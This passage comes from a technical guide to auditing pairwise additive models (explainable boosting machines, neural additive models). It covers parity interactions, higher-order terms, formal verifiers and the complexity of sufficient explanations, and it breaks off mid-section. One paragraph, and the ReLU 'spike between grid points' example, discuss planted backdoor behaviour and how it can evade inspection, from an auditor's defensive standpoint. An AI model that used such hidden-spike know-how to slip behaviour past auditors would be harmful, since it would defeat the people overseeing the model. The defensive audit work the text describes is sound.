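If a network is a sum of single-input and pair terms, its score cannot contain an interaction among three inputs. In a pairwise loan model, for example, the interaction between late payments and credit use must be equally strong for borrowers with short and long credit histories. An auditor can test this by computing the four-point difference for late payments and credit use at two lengths of credit history and subtracting one result from the other. In a pairwise model the answer is always zero, because $f_{12}$, the term for late payments and credit use, contributes the same amount to both four-point differences and the other terms contribute nothing.

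That guarantee covers the model, but real outcomes may still depend on three inputs together. If they do, a pairwise model will make errors that its curves and heatmaps do not show.

### A combination that leaves no trace in any pair

Suppose a machine has three valves, each open half the time and independently of the others, and it fails whenever an odd number of them are open. Write +1 for an open valve and for a failure, and −1 for a closed valve and for normal running. The outcome is then a *parity*, $y = x_1x_2x_3$:

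| First valve, second valve | Third open | Third closed | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, open | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Open, closed | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Closed, open | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Closed, closed | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The same holds for the other two pairs of valves, so an engineer who knows the states of two valves can predict failures no better than one who knows none of them. The best pairwise model outputs 0 for every machine and has a mean squared error of 1. Adding a single three-way term would reduce the error to 0. FAST and other pairwise screens look for averages that differ from zero. Here those averages are all zero, so collecting more data only brings the estimates closer to zero.

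As in the two-valve example, this depends on how often each valve is open. The best pairwise model would explain about 12% of the variance if each valve were open 60% of the time, and about 94% if each were open 90% of the time.

### The cost of searching by order

Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples, 230,300 quadruples and about 10 billion sets of ten. An auditor who suspects a three-way parity can test every triple by multiplying its three columns and correlating the product with the outcome. With 10,000 cases this takes about 200 million products, which a computer can calculate quickly. If the outcomes contain no noise, the auditor needs very few cases. A wrong triple agrees with each case half the time, so after 20 cases the expected number of wrong triples that fit them all is about 0.02.

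Larger parities are hard to find because there are many candidates and a search cannot approach the right one step by step. Barak, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that a guess at the relevant inputs has zero correlation with the outcome unless it is exactly right, so a guess with nine of ten inputs correct looks the same as one with none correct. According to a theorem described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), any method that learns arbitrary parities from averages over the data needs either exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones.

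Without noise, algebra avoids this difficulty. If 0 and 1 replace −1 and +1, a parity depends only on whether the sum of its inputs is odd or even. Each case then gives one linear equation for the unknown set of inputs, and a computer can solve the equations by elimination. Noise makes this method fail because elimination adds equations together, and their errors accumulate. If 5% of outcomes are wrong, a sum of 25 equations is correct only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

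Researchers believe that no fast general method exists for noisy parities, but nobody has proved it. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026) lists the question as open. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) describes the problem as widely conjectured to be hard even when noise is rare. The search is easier if only $k$ of the $n$ inputs matter. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that the best known algorithm then takes about $n^{ck}$ steps for some $c$ below 1. This is faster than trying every set of $k$ inputs, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with $k$. An auditor can therefore search thoroughly for triples, and perhaps for quadruples, but not for combinations of every size.

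Ordinary neural networks can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on parities of two to four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30, with new cases at every step. Each kind solved each problem in at least a fifth of the runs at one or more learning rates. For most kinds, the error stayed near chance for a long time, then fell quickly. Someone who stopped training during the flat stretch would have concluded that the inputs were useless.

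### When correlation turns triples into pairs

Correlated inputs make three-way effects easier to approximate with pairs. In their 2023 comparison of pairwise models, Hu and colleagues simulated an outcome with two three-way terms. One was $0.5x_1x_2x_3$, and the other was $0.5x_5x_6$, counted only when $x_4$ was positive. These are the test errors with 500,000 cases, where noise alone contributes 0.25:

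| Correlation between relevant inputs | XGBoost | GAMI-Net | GAMI-Lin-T | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.337 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.570 |
| 0.5 | 0.386 | 0.335 | 0.337 | 0.764 |

XGBoost could combine any number of inputs, while the other three were pairwise models. (GAMI-Lin-T is the version of GAMI-Tree from the home-loan example.) With uncorrelated inputs, XGBoost had a much lower error. No pairwise model can express part of the two three-way terms. That part has a variance of about 0.31, and adding the noise variance gives 0.56, almost exactly the error of the pairwise models.

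When the inputs had a correlation of 0.5, GAMI-Net and GAMI-Lin-T beat XGBoost, although the formula contained the same three-way terms. When $x_3$ tends to move with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ resembles pairwise functions such as $x_1^2x_2$. For normally distributed inputs with this correlation, the best pairwise function of the three explains about 93% of the product's variance. Omitting the term $0.5x_1x_2x_3$ therefore adds only about 0.06 to the error, compared with 0.25 when the inputs are independent. XGBoost could represent the three-way terms but estimated the whole function less precisely, which added more to its error than omitting those terms added to the error of the two pairwise models. EBM did badly because it fits the single-input terms first and does not revise them after adding pairs, which matters when the single-input and pairwise terms overlap.

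An auditor who saw only the second row might conclude that the outcome has no three-way effects. The pairwise approximation also works only while the inputs stay correlated. If they became independent, $x_1x_2x_3$ would be uncorrelated with every function of two of them, and the approximation would predict worse than leaving the term out.

### Adding higher-order terms to the network

A builder can also put larger terms into the model. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, choose these terms with the help of an ordinary network:

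1. Train an unrestricted network on the data.
2. Measure how strongly each input affects its output, and keep the inputs above a threshold.
3. Measure the interaction strength of pairs whose inputs both passed, using squared differences like the four-point difference, and keep the strong pairs.
4. Do the same for triples in which at least two of the three pairs passed, and continue to larger sets up to a chosen order.
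5. Train a new additive network with one small subnetwork for each set that passed.

This is a heredity rule, but unlike GAMI-Net's, it does not discard a parity. Enouen and Liu prove that, for independent and balanced yes-or-no inputs, the measured strength of a set is the total squared size of all the interactions that contain it. In the valve example, the three-way term contains every valve and every pair of valves, so each has a strength of 1. The search succeeds if the first network has learned the parity, but if training stopped on the flat stretch, the network has no interaction to measure.

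The drawback is that the search also selects sets of inputs that have no effect of their own. For the valves, it would select seven terms, six of them unnecessary. With no cap on the order, a single ten-way interaction would make it select 1,023 terms.

Enouen and Liu tested the method with different caps on the order. These are their mean squared errors on five datasets:

| Dataset | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Unrestricted network |
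|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| Californian house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Release year of songs | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |

Going from pairs to triples reduced the error by 8% on the house price data and by about 1% on the song data, had almost no effect on the bicycle and wine data, and made the energy model worse. The clearest gain came when Enouen and Liu added selected triples to a different design, NODE-GA2M, which reduced its error on the house price data from 0.222 to 0.175.

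On the songs and on a physics dataset called Higgs, the unrestricted network beat even the fifth-order model. Enouen and Liu infer that these datasets contain important interactions of more than five inputs. This is doubtful, because in their own results NODE-GA2M, which has no terms above order two, also beat the fifth-order model on both datasets. At least part of the gap must have another cause, such as the small subnetworks or the choice of terms.

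Higher-order terms are also harder to read. In the house-price model, one term combined latitude, longitude and population. Enouen and Liu displayed it with maps of three regions at a low and a high population. The effect of population in Los Angeles and San Francisco differed from its effect on the rural northern coast, where a high population went with higher prices. They had to look into how the data were collected to explain this. The population figure counts people per census block, and dense cities have more and smaller blocks, so a high count does not always mean a crowded area. Even their pairwise model of deaths in intensive care, which had 30 inputs, needed 45 plots.

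Kim, Choi and Kim (2022), in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, avoid selection altogether. Their model includes every product of up to $t$ inputs' shape functions, using identities such as

$$\sum_{i<j<k} a_ia_ja_k = \tfrac{1}{6}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum a_i\big)^3 - 3\big(\textstyle\sum a_i\big)\big(\textstyle\sum a_i^2\big) + 2\textstyle\sum a_i^3\Big]$$

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the right-hand side is $(216 - 252 + 72)/6 = 6$, which is their product. The computer needs only three running totals, however many triples there are. But with 50 inputs, a person inspecting the model would have to read 19,600 three-way terms.

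### Checking a pairwise model for missing combinations

An auditor can compare the pairwise model with an unrestricted one on the same test cases. If the unrestricted model is clearly better, the pairwise model is missing something, but this may be a pair that screening overlooked or a badly fitted curve rather than a combination of three or more inputs. Boosted trees can help distinguish these explanations, because trees with two levels of splits allow interactions no larger than pairs, and a third level allows triples. If three-level trees predict better than two-level trees after careful tuning of both, the outcome probably depends on some triple.

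A single benchmark can mislead. In the bicycle data, one pair of inputs, the hour and whether it is a working day, accounts for more than half the variance. But the unrestricted network's error was 0.374, close to the 0.387 of the model with no interactions, so an auditor who relied on this comparison would have concluded that interactions hardly matter.

Standard decision trees can miss a balanced parity because they choose, at each step, the input that best predicts the outcome by itself, and no single input in a balanced parity predicts it. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) analyze this problem for independent, balanced yes-or-no inputs in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*. By their bound, if the outcome is the XOR of two inputs out of 101, such a tree will on average leave at least half the variance unexplained, even with 8 million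 cases. Random forests have the same problem.

The trees do much better when some of the inputs in a combination also have effects alone or in smaller combinations. In $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, the tree can find $x_1$ and $x_2$ by their own effects, and $x_3$ becomes useful once the tree has split on both. Tan and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed then typically grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) shows with a constructed example that trees that look ahead before choosing a split can find some of the parities that standard trees miss. An auditor should therefore use at least one benchmark that is not a standard tree model, such as a network trained well past the point where its error seems to have settled.

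The auditor should also look for patterns in the pairwise model's residuals. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs divide 1,600 test cases into eight groups of 200, and the average residual is +0.3 in four groups and −0.3 in the other four, arranged as in the valve table. The residuals then average zero at every setting of any one or two of these inputs, so only the three-way breakdown shows the pattern. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, the three-way pattern is 12 standard errors from zero. Correcting for all 19,600 triples raises the significance threshold from about 2 standard errors to 4.7, which this pattern would still exceed.

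Rare combinations are a bigger problem for triples than for pairs. If each of three independent inputs is present in 10% of cases, about 100 cases in 10,000 have a given pair, but only about 10 have all three. Continuous inputs also have to be cut into bands, and badly placed cuts can hide a pattern, as in FAST.

If neither check finds anything, the outcome may have no important higher-order interactions, but the benchmarks may also have failed to learn one, or correlated inputs may have allowed pairwise terms to approximate it. To find out what the checks can detect, the auditor can add an artificial three-way effect of known size to the recorded outcomes and repeat the whole procedure, including training every model. If the benchmarks miss an artificial effect of 0.3, their failure to find a real one of that size is little evidence that none exists. If they reliably find artificial effects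 of 0.1 for many different triples, the auditor can report that a three-way effect of that size and shape is unlikely among people like those in the data. Larger combinations and rarer groups would need separate tests.

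## Searching the finished terms for combinations that change a decision

After training, an auditor can search the model's terms for dangerous combinations without any recorded outcomes. The search covers only what the model contains, so it cannot reveal a combination of three inputs that matters in the world but is missing from the model. A computer can list the contribution of every pair of values within seconds, but finding the smallest set of inputs that determines a particular decision can be much harder, even when every term is visible.

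### Checking every cell

Suppose a pairwise model has 50 inputs, each divided into 32 bands, and a term for every input and every pair. The 50 curves have 1,600 cells in total, and the 1,225 heatmaps have 1,024 cells each, which brings the total to about 1.26 million. A table with one cell for every combination of bands across the 50 inputs would need $32^{50}$ cells, about $10^{75}$, which is too many for any computer to list.

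The best argument for the additive form is that searching its terms can reveal planted behaviour that could stay hidden in other networks. The terms of an explainable boosting machine are already tables. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) notes that its single-input functions are piecewise constant, so a list of the bands describes them completely. If somebody planted a large contribution in one cell, a search of all the cells would find it. For networks in general, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently find some kinds of planted behaviour, even with full access to the weights.

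The auditor can also work out how much one input matters for every possible case. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) states the principle for models without interactions: moving input $j$ from $a$ to $b$ changes the log-odds by $f_j(b) - f_j(a)$, whatever the other inputs are. With pair terms, the change becomes

$$f_j(b) - f_j(a) + \sum_{k \neq j} \big[f_{jk}(b, x_k) - f_{jk}(a, x_k)\big]$$

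The effect of changing one input now depends on the other inputs, but each of them appears in only one bracket, so the auditor can choose each $x_k$ separately to maximize its bracket. Adding up these maxima gives the exact largest effect over every setting of the other 49 inputs. Checking one change of one input takes 49 × 32 = 1,568 subtractions, and checking all possible changes of all 50 inputs takes about 78 million, which is still quick.

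With this method, an auditor can prove statements such as "a late payment never lowers anyone's predicted risk". In the loan model, a late payment adds 1.0 at low credit use and 2.0 at high use, and no other pair term contains it, so its effect is between 1.0 and 2.0 for every borrower. The method would not work with a three-way term, because the best value for one of the other inputs could then depend on the value chosen for another.

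Some of the cells contain no training cases. Suppose there are 10,000 cases and each input is divided into bands that hold equal numbers of them. If two inputs are independent, each cell of their heatmap contains about ten cases, and hardly any cell is empty. If the inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, about a third of the cells are empty. The model still has values for these cells, which depend on the training method. A decision tree gives an empty cell the value of the leaf that covers it, which was learned from cases in other cells. A neural term extends its surface from the nearest data in a way that nobody chose. Test accuracy hardly depends on these values, because test cases rarely fall in the empty cells either.

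The auditor can list the empty cells and sort them by how much they change the score. Before judging a cell, the auditor should add the two single-input curves to the heatmap, because a large heatmap value may only offset the curves. The builder can then replace an alarming value with a cautious one, or have a person review applicants who fall in that cell.

Nearly every new applicant has a combination of 50 values that does not appear in the training data, since 10,000 cases can fill at most 10,000 of the $10^{75}$ joint cells. But that applicant's score in a pairwise model may still come entirely from cells with plenty of data. An auditor can therefore check how well the data support each part of the score, which is impossible with the joint table.

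Pair terms make the model's highest possible score harder to find. Without them, the auditor adds up the highest points of the curves. With them, the highest cells may need different values of the same input. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no inputs and three pair terms, one for each pair, and each term adds 1 if its two inputs differ. The highest cells add up to 3, but at least two of the inputs must agree, so no case scores above 2. The total of 3 is a safe upper limit, but it is too high. With many inputs, finding the highest score for terms like these is the *maximum cut* problem, and no known method solves every large instance quickly.

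### Spikes between the grid points

A neural term has no cells. An auditor can evaluate it on a fine grid, but it can do anything between the grid points. Three ReLU units are enough to hide a spike:

$$10{,}000\,\big[\max(0, x - 0.5001) - 2\max(0, x - 0.5005) + \max(0, x - 0.5009)\big]$$

This function is zero up to 0.5001, rises to 4 at 0.5005 and returns to zero by 0.5009. An auditor who evaluates it at every multiple of 0.001 from 0 to 1 will get zero each time and draw a flat line, but an applicant whose value is 0.5005 has 4 added to their log-odds.

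A *verifier* is a program that proves statements about a network for all inputs in a range. The simplest kind passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If $x$ lies between 0.500 and 0.501, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.0009, the second's between 0 and 0.0005 and the third's between 0 and 0.0001. The whole function must then lie between −10 and 10. These bounds are loose, since the true range is 0 to 4, but they always include any spike.

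Splitting the range tightens the bounds. Between 0.500 and 0.5005 the second and third units are always zero, and the same calculation gives exactly 0 to 4. Modern verifiers such as α,β-CROWN replace the plain ranges with sloping lines, which give tighter bounds even before splitting, and split where necessary. An auditor can also ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the function stays above −1 throughout the range, and each answer halves the interval in which the minimum can lie.

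Terms with one or two inputs are small networks, so verifying them takes much less computation than verifying a large network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) caution in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks and that they have numerical tolerances and time limits.

### Combinations that need no interaction term

An auditor who has checked every term can still miss a combination that decides cases. For example, a model might have a constant of −6, three yes-or-no inputs that each add 2.5 to the score, and no interaction terms.

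| Inputs present | Score | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| One | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| Two | −1.0 | 26.9% |
| Three | +1.5 | 81.8% |

If the system raises an alarm at 50%, it does so only when all three inputs are present. The cutoff therefore creates a three-way AND interaction in the decision, even though the four-point difference of the score is zero for every pair. With a cutoff of 25%, any two inputs would trigger the alarm, and with a cutoff of 2%, any one would.

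If the model had 50 inputs like these, 19,600 triples would trigger the alarm, and none of them would appear in the list of terms. If each input added only 0.35, no single curve would look suspicious, but the score would still rise above zero once 18 inputs were present.

The guarantee that a model contains no interactions above a certain order therefore applies to its score, not its decisions. A report on a deployed system should state the cutoff, and auditors have to audit the decisions again if the cutoff changes.

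### Interactions that disappear on another scale

A cutoff is an extreme case of changing the scale, but milder changes can also create or remove interactions. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, describes an imaginary memory experiment with two conditions, in which people answer after 5 or 20 seconds. The share of correct answers falls more in one condition than in the other, so a researcher might conclude that people forget faster in that condition. The researcher wants to know about the information stored in memory, which the share of correct answers measures only indirectly. Loftus drew four possible increasing relationships between stored information and the share of correct answers. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it, and the fourth reversed it, so that people forgot faster in the other condition.

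*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that it credits to Loftus. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

The same can happen to a pair term in an audit. Suppose two risk factors produce these probabilities:

| | Second factor absent | Second factor present |
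|---|---|---|
| First factor absent | 10% | 30% |
| First factor present | 20% | 40% |

The first factor adds 10 percentage points in both columns, so there is no interaction in the probabilities. On the log-odds scale it adds 0.81 in the first column and 0.44 in the second, so a model with a log-odds link needs a pair term to reproduce the table. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) reports the opposite pattern in a widely cited example of biological interaction. The interaction was detected with a model of the probabilities themselves, but models with log and log-odds links gave no evidence of it.

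Changing the scale cannot always get rid of an interaction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, at least one of two common scales, risk differences and risk ratios, must show an interaction. The reason takes one line of algebra. Write $p_{00}$ for the risk with neither factor, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ for the risks with one, and $p_{11}$ for the risk with both. If there is no interaction in the differences, $p_{11} = p_{10} + p_{01} - p_{00}$. If there is none in the ratios, $p_{11} = p_{10}p_{01}/p_{00}$. Both can hold only if

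$$(p_{10} - p_{00})(p_{01} - p_{00}) = 0$$

which means that one of the factors has no effect when the other is absent.

Loftus shows that only crossover interactions remain under every increasing change of scale. In these, the order of the results for one factor depends on the level of the other. If a late payment raises the score at low credit use and lowers it at high use, no such rescaling can make the two effects equal. If it raises the score in both groups by different amounts, some rescaling of the four scores can make the effects equal. An auditor who reports a pair term should therefore say whether its effect changes sign, because that finding does not depend on the scale.

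Decisions don't depend on the choice of scale. The people with a score above 0 are the same people with a probability above 50%, and any other increasing scale gives the same group if the cutoff is moved to match. The auditor can therefore avoid the question of scale by asking which inputs determine a decision.

### Which inputs settle a decision

A *sufficient explanation* of a decision is a set of inputs that, when held at their current values, fixes the decision for all values of the other inputs within a stated range. In the alarm model, when all three inputs are present, the score is 1.5. Freeing any one of them could lower the score by 2.5 points and cancel the alarm, so the only sufficient explanation is all three together. This explanation contains the triple, which the list of terms does not show. When no inputs are present, holding any one of them at "absent" is enough to fix the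 decision, because the other two can raise the score only to −1.

The set of all inputs is always sufficient, so the useful explanations are small ones. A common search method starts with all the inputs held fixed and releases them one at a time, keeping each release only if a verifier confirms that the decision still cannot change. The result depends on the order. Suppose an applicant is 3 points above the cutoff, and releasing each of four inputs could lower the score by up to 2.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 points. If the search releases the 2.5-point input first, only 0.5 points of margin remain, so it can release only the 0.5-point input and must hold the other two. If it starts with the input that could lower the score least and works upward, it can release three inputs for a total drop of at most 2.5 points and hold only one.

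In a model without interactions, each input has a largest possible drop, which is how far its curve can fall within the allowed range. These drops add up, so releasing the inputs with the smallest drops first always gives the smallest possible explanation. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for NAMs. A verifier puts upper and lower bounds on each curve's minimum, and the algorithm tightens these bounds for all the inputs in parallel until it can sort the inputs by drop. It then uses binary search to find how many inputs it can release from the sorted list, which takes about six queries to the whole model for 50 inputs. Sorting takes longer if two drops are nearly equal, but the total number of queries grows at worst in proportion to the size of the model's description. For general networks, the known methods need a number of queries that grows exponentially with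 the number of inputs.

The experiments compared the algorithm with two versions of the one-at-a-time search, one using a fixed order of inputs and one starting with the inputs to which the model is least sensitive. On breast cancer data, the algorithm's explanations averaged 4.0 inputs, against more than 16 for both searches, and it took 36 seconds instead of about 635. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit lines, its explanations averaged 5.6 inputs, against 15.6 and 9.5 for the two searches, but it was slower, taking 318 seconds against 146 and 250.

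Bassan and colleagues also tested whether sampling could replace the verifier. They evaluated each curve at 1,000 evenly spaced points, which cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds. A verifier then confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on a credit dataset and 25% on HELOC, so sampling 1,000 points is clearly not a safe substitute for a proof for this purpose. Even a small error in a curve's estimated minimum can make an explanation fail, because a search for the smallest explanation lets as many inputs vary as it can, which often leaves little room before the decision changes. The low confirmation rates therefore don't show that the curves were full of tall spikes.

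### Which questions are hard without interactions

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses how hard it is to answer various questions about additive models with one input per term. A problem counts as easy here if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. *NP-complete* and *coNP-complete* problems have no known fast method that works in every case, and most researchers believe none exists. *#P-complete* problems involve counting solutions and are probably harder still. The suffix "-hard", as in *NP-hard*, means at least as difficult as every problem in the class.

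| Question | Inputs with a few fixed values, such as bands | Continuous inputs, neural terms |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest sufficient explanation? | Easy | coNP-hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs whose change could flip this decision? | Easy | NP-complete |
| How much credit for the score does each input get (Shapley values)? | Easy | #P-complete |
| Is this input unable to change any decision? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
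| For what share of the other inputs' values does the decision stay the same? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three questions are easy to answer when inputs are cut into bands, because a computer can read the minimum, maximum or average of each curve from its table. They are also easy for continuous inputs if the curves are made of cubic pieces, since calculus gives their peaks and averages. A neural curve has to be searched for its lowest point, and the search can miss a spike. Cutting inputs into bands before training therefore makes a model easier to audit as well as to plot.

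The paper also lists boosted trees as hard for continuous inputs, which is difficult to reconcile with how ordinary trees work. If every split compares one input with a threshold, n splits on an input divide its range into at most n + 1 pieces, and a computer can go through them one by one.

The fourth question is hard to answer even with bands. An input whose curve varies by only 0.01 changes a decision if the other 49 contributions can add up to a total within 0.01 of the cutoff. Checking this may require trying a vast number of combinations. The last question is hard for a similar reason.

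Rounding makes the combinations easier to count. If the builder rounds every contribution to two decimals and all totals lie between −20 and 20, there are only 4,001 possible totals. A computer can add one input at a time and record how many combinations reach each total, which takes about 6.4 million additions for 50 inputs with 32 bands each. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz use this kind of counting for the last question, and the same counts also answer the fourth. The builder should deploy the rounded tables, since otherwise the answers describe a slightly different model.

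### What interaction terms do to the search

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz left interactions for later work. Refaeli and colleagues study them and state that, for interactions of some fixed order, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is as hard as in a general network. The problem then combines a search for a small set of inputs with a check that no setting of the remaining inputs changes the decision. Under standard assumptions, the number of verifier queries must grow exponentially in the worst case.

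The theorem does not specify the order of the interactions, so it does not establish that pairs are enough to cause this difficulty. The written proof also needs repair, because it starts from formulas whose size limit would cap the number of inputs, and the problem is easy when that number is capped.

Pair terms make at least one step hard. To check whether a given set of inputs is sufficient to settle a decision, the auditor needs the lowest score that the remaining free inputs can produce, and with pair terms finding it can be a maximum-cut problem. Freeing two inputs together can also lower the score by more or less than the sum of what freeing each one separately would. Even with all 1.26 million cells, the auditor may therefore be unable to determine quickly which inputs settle a decision.

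Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around the difficulty. One is a stricter definition. A set is *strongly sufficient* if the decision stays the same even when every term may choose its own values for the free inputs, without agreeing with the other terms. Their example has three yes-or-no inputs and two pair terms:

| Value of $x_2$ (with $x_1 = x_3 = 1$) | $f_{12}$ | $f_{23}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
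| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so holding $x_1$ and $x_3$ fixed is sufficient. The stricter definition allows $x_2$ to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, which gives a score of $-2 - 2 = -4$, so the set fails. This is a false alarm, because no real case has both values of $x_2$. Every strongly sufficient set is still sufficient in the ordinary sense, because the stricter definition also covers every case in which each variable has the same value in all terms.

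With private copies, costs add up again. Let $\Delta_T$ be the most that term $T$ can move the score towards the cutoff when its free inputs vary. A set is strongly sufficient exactly when

$$\sum_T \Delta_T \le |F(x)|$$

where $|F(x)|$ is the distance between the case's score and the cutoff at zero. In the example, freeing $x_2$ costs nothing in the first term, which is already at its minimum, and 5 in the second. The total of 5 exceeds the distance of 1. A pair term has three possible sets of free inputs (either one, or both), so a model with 22 inputs and every pair needs 715 such costs. A verifier brackets each of them, and an optimisation program looks for the smallest set that satisfies the inequality. If optimistic and pessimistic brackets give the same size, the search is finished. Otherwise the verifier narrows the brackets and the program runs again, and the number of rounds is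 at most proportional to the size of the model's description.

The other way around the difficulty is to keep the ordinary definition and restrict the model. Terms that share an input go into the same group, so the pairs (income, age) and (age, credit history) form a group of three inputs. No two groups share an input, so giving each group its own copy of its inputs cannot produce conflicting values. The algorithm then finds the smallest ordinary explanation, and the computation it needs depends mainly on the size of the largest group.

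Requiring small groups of linked inputs is stricter than requiring a short list of pairs, because a chain of 49 pairs can link all 50 inputs into one group. InterpretML's default for 50 inputs is 45 pairs, which would typically join more than half of the inputs into one group if the pairs were chosen at random. Refaeli and colleagues found small groups when they let an automatic method choose the interactions. The largest contained three or four inputs on two medical datasets, but those datasets had only 8 and 13 inputs.

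An auditor may instead want to know which inputs could flip the decision if changed. A set of inputs can flip it exactly when holding all the other inputs fixed is not sufficient to guarantee the decision. The method with separate groups also answers this question, but the method with private copies does not, because it may return a change that no real case could make. In the three-input example, it would wrongly report that changing $x_2$ flips the decision.

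### Nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine datasets, using pairwise models. They trained one model with every possible pair for the stricter definition and another with small separate groups for the ordinary one. Free inputs could move by at most 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation for a continuous input. The table gives the average explanation size as a percentage of all inputs. The "best search" is whichever of the two one-at-a-time searches found smaller sets.

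| Dataset | All pairs, strict method | All pairs, best search | Small groups, exact method | Small groups, best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 25.7 | 45.2 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| California Housing | 19.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS | 50.6 | 39.9 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Diabetes | 10.2 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
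| German Credit | 64.9 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 54.8 |
| Heart Disease | 29.1 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| HELOC | 38.4 | 72.0 | 21.1 | 55.2 |

With all pairs, the strict method found smaller sets than both searches on only four datasets, because it rejects some sets that are sufficient in the ordinary sense. It was faster than both searches on every dataset except California Housing. With small groups, the exact method found the smallest sets on all nine datasets and was fastest on seven of them.

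The differences are largest on HELOC, which has 22 inputs. In the model with all pairs, the strict method held about 8 inputs on average and took 910 seconds per applicant, while the better search held about 16 and took 3,596 seconds. In the model with small groups, the exact method held between 4 and 5 inputs and took 710 seconds, compared with about 12 inputs and 2,991 seconds. The search had a limit of about an hour per applicant, and a further analysis of the all-pairs model included only 70 of the 2,000 applicants, those for whom both the strict method and the fixed-order search finished. So the gap in size is probably partly due to searches that ran out of time before they had released all the inputs they could. Restricting the model to small groups did not reduce its accuracy. It was right in 74.1% of cases, compared with 72.5% for the model with all pairs.

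On two datasets with eight inputs, Refaeli and colleagues could find the true minimum by trying subsets in order of size. The strict method's sets averaged 0.82 inputs on Diabetes, against a true minimum of 0.62, and 1.57 on California Housing, against 1.26. An average below one means that some patients' decisions stay the same with no inputs held fixed. This shows limited stability, because each input could move by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

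When the team let the continuous inputs in the Heart Disease model take any value between the lowest and highest in the training data, the average explanation grew from 29% of the inputs to 61%. An auditor who reads that five measurements "guarantee" a diagnosis should therefore ask how much the other inputs may vary. In one such case, the model predicts that a patient has no heart disease. The strict method returned five inputs, including chest-pain type and exercise-induced angina, and one of the searches returned eight. Refaeli and colleagues add that no explanation has four or fewer inputs, but their calculation proves this only for the strict definition, so a smaller ordinary explanation may still exist.

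Interaction terms also cost time. On Bike Sharing, a model without them needed less than 2 seconds per explanation, compared with 61 for the strict method with all pairs and 243 for the exact method with small groups. Refaeli and colleagues then allowed larger terms in the small-group model, with at most four, five and six inputs per group:

| Inputs in the largest term | Accuracy | Average explanation, out of 12 inputs | Average time | Cases solved |
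|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.6% | 2.82 | 243 s | Nearly all |
| 3 | 91.8% | 2.90 | 914 s | Nearly all |
| 4 | 93.0% | 3.37 | 3,501 s | 31.8% |

The size and time for the last model cover only the cases the method solved within its one-hour limit, which were probably the easier ones. Four-way terms raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points compared with pairwise terms, but more than two thirds of the decisions then had no certified explanation.

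## Reading the terms: what people catch and what input names conceal

A program can prove that a late payment never lowers a borrower's predicted risk, but the auditor needs people who know the subject to judge whether a term makes sense. They compare each curve and heatmap with what they know about patients or borrowers, which only works if each input means what its name suggests.

### How a model learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients

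In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

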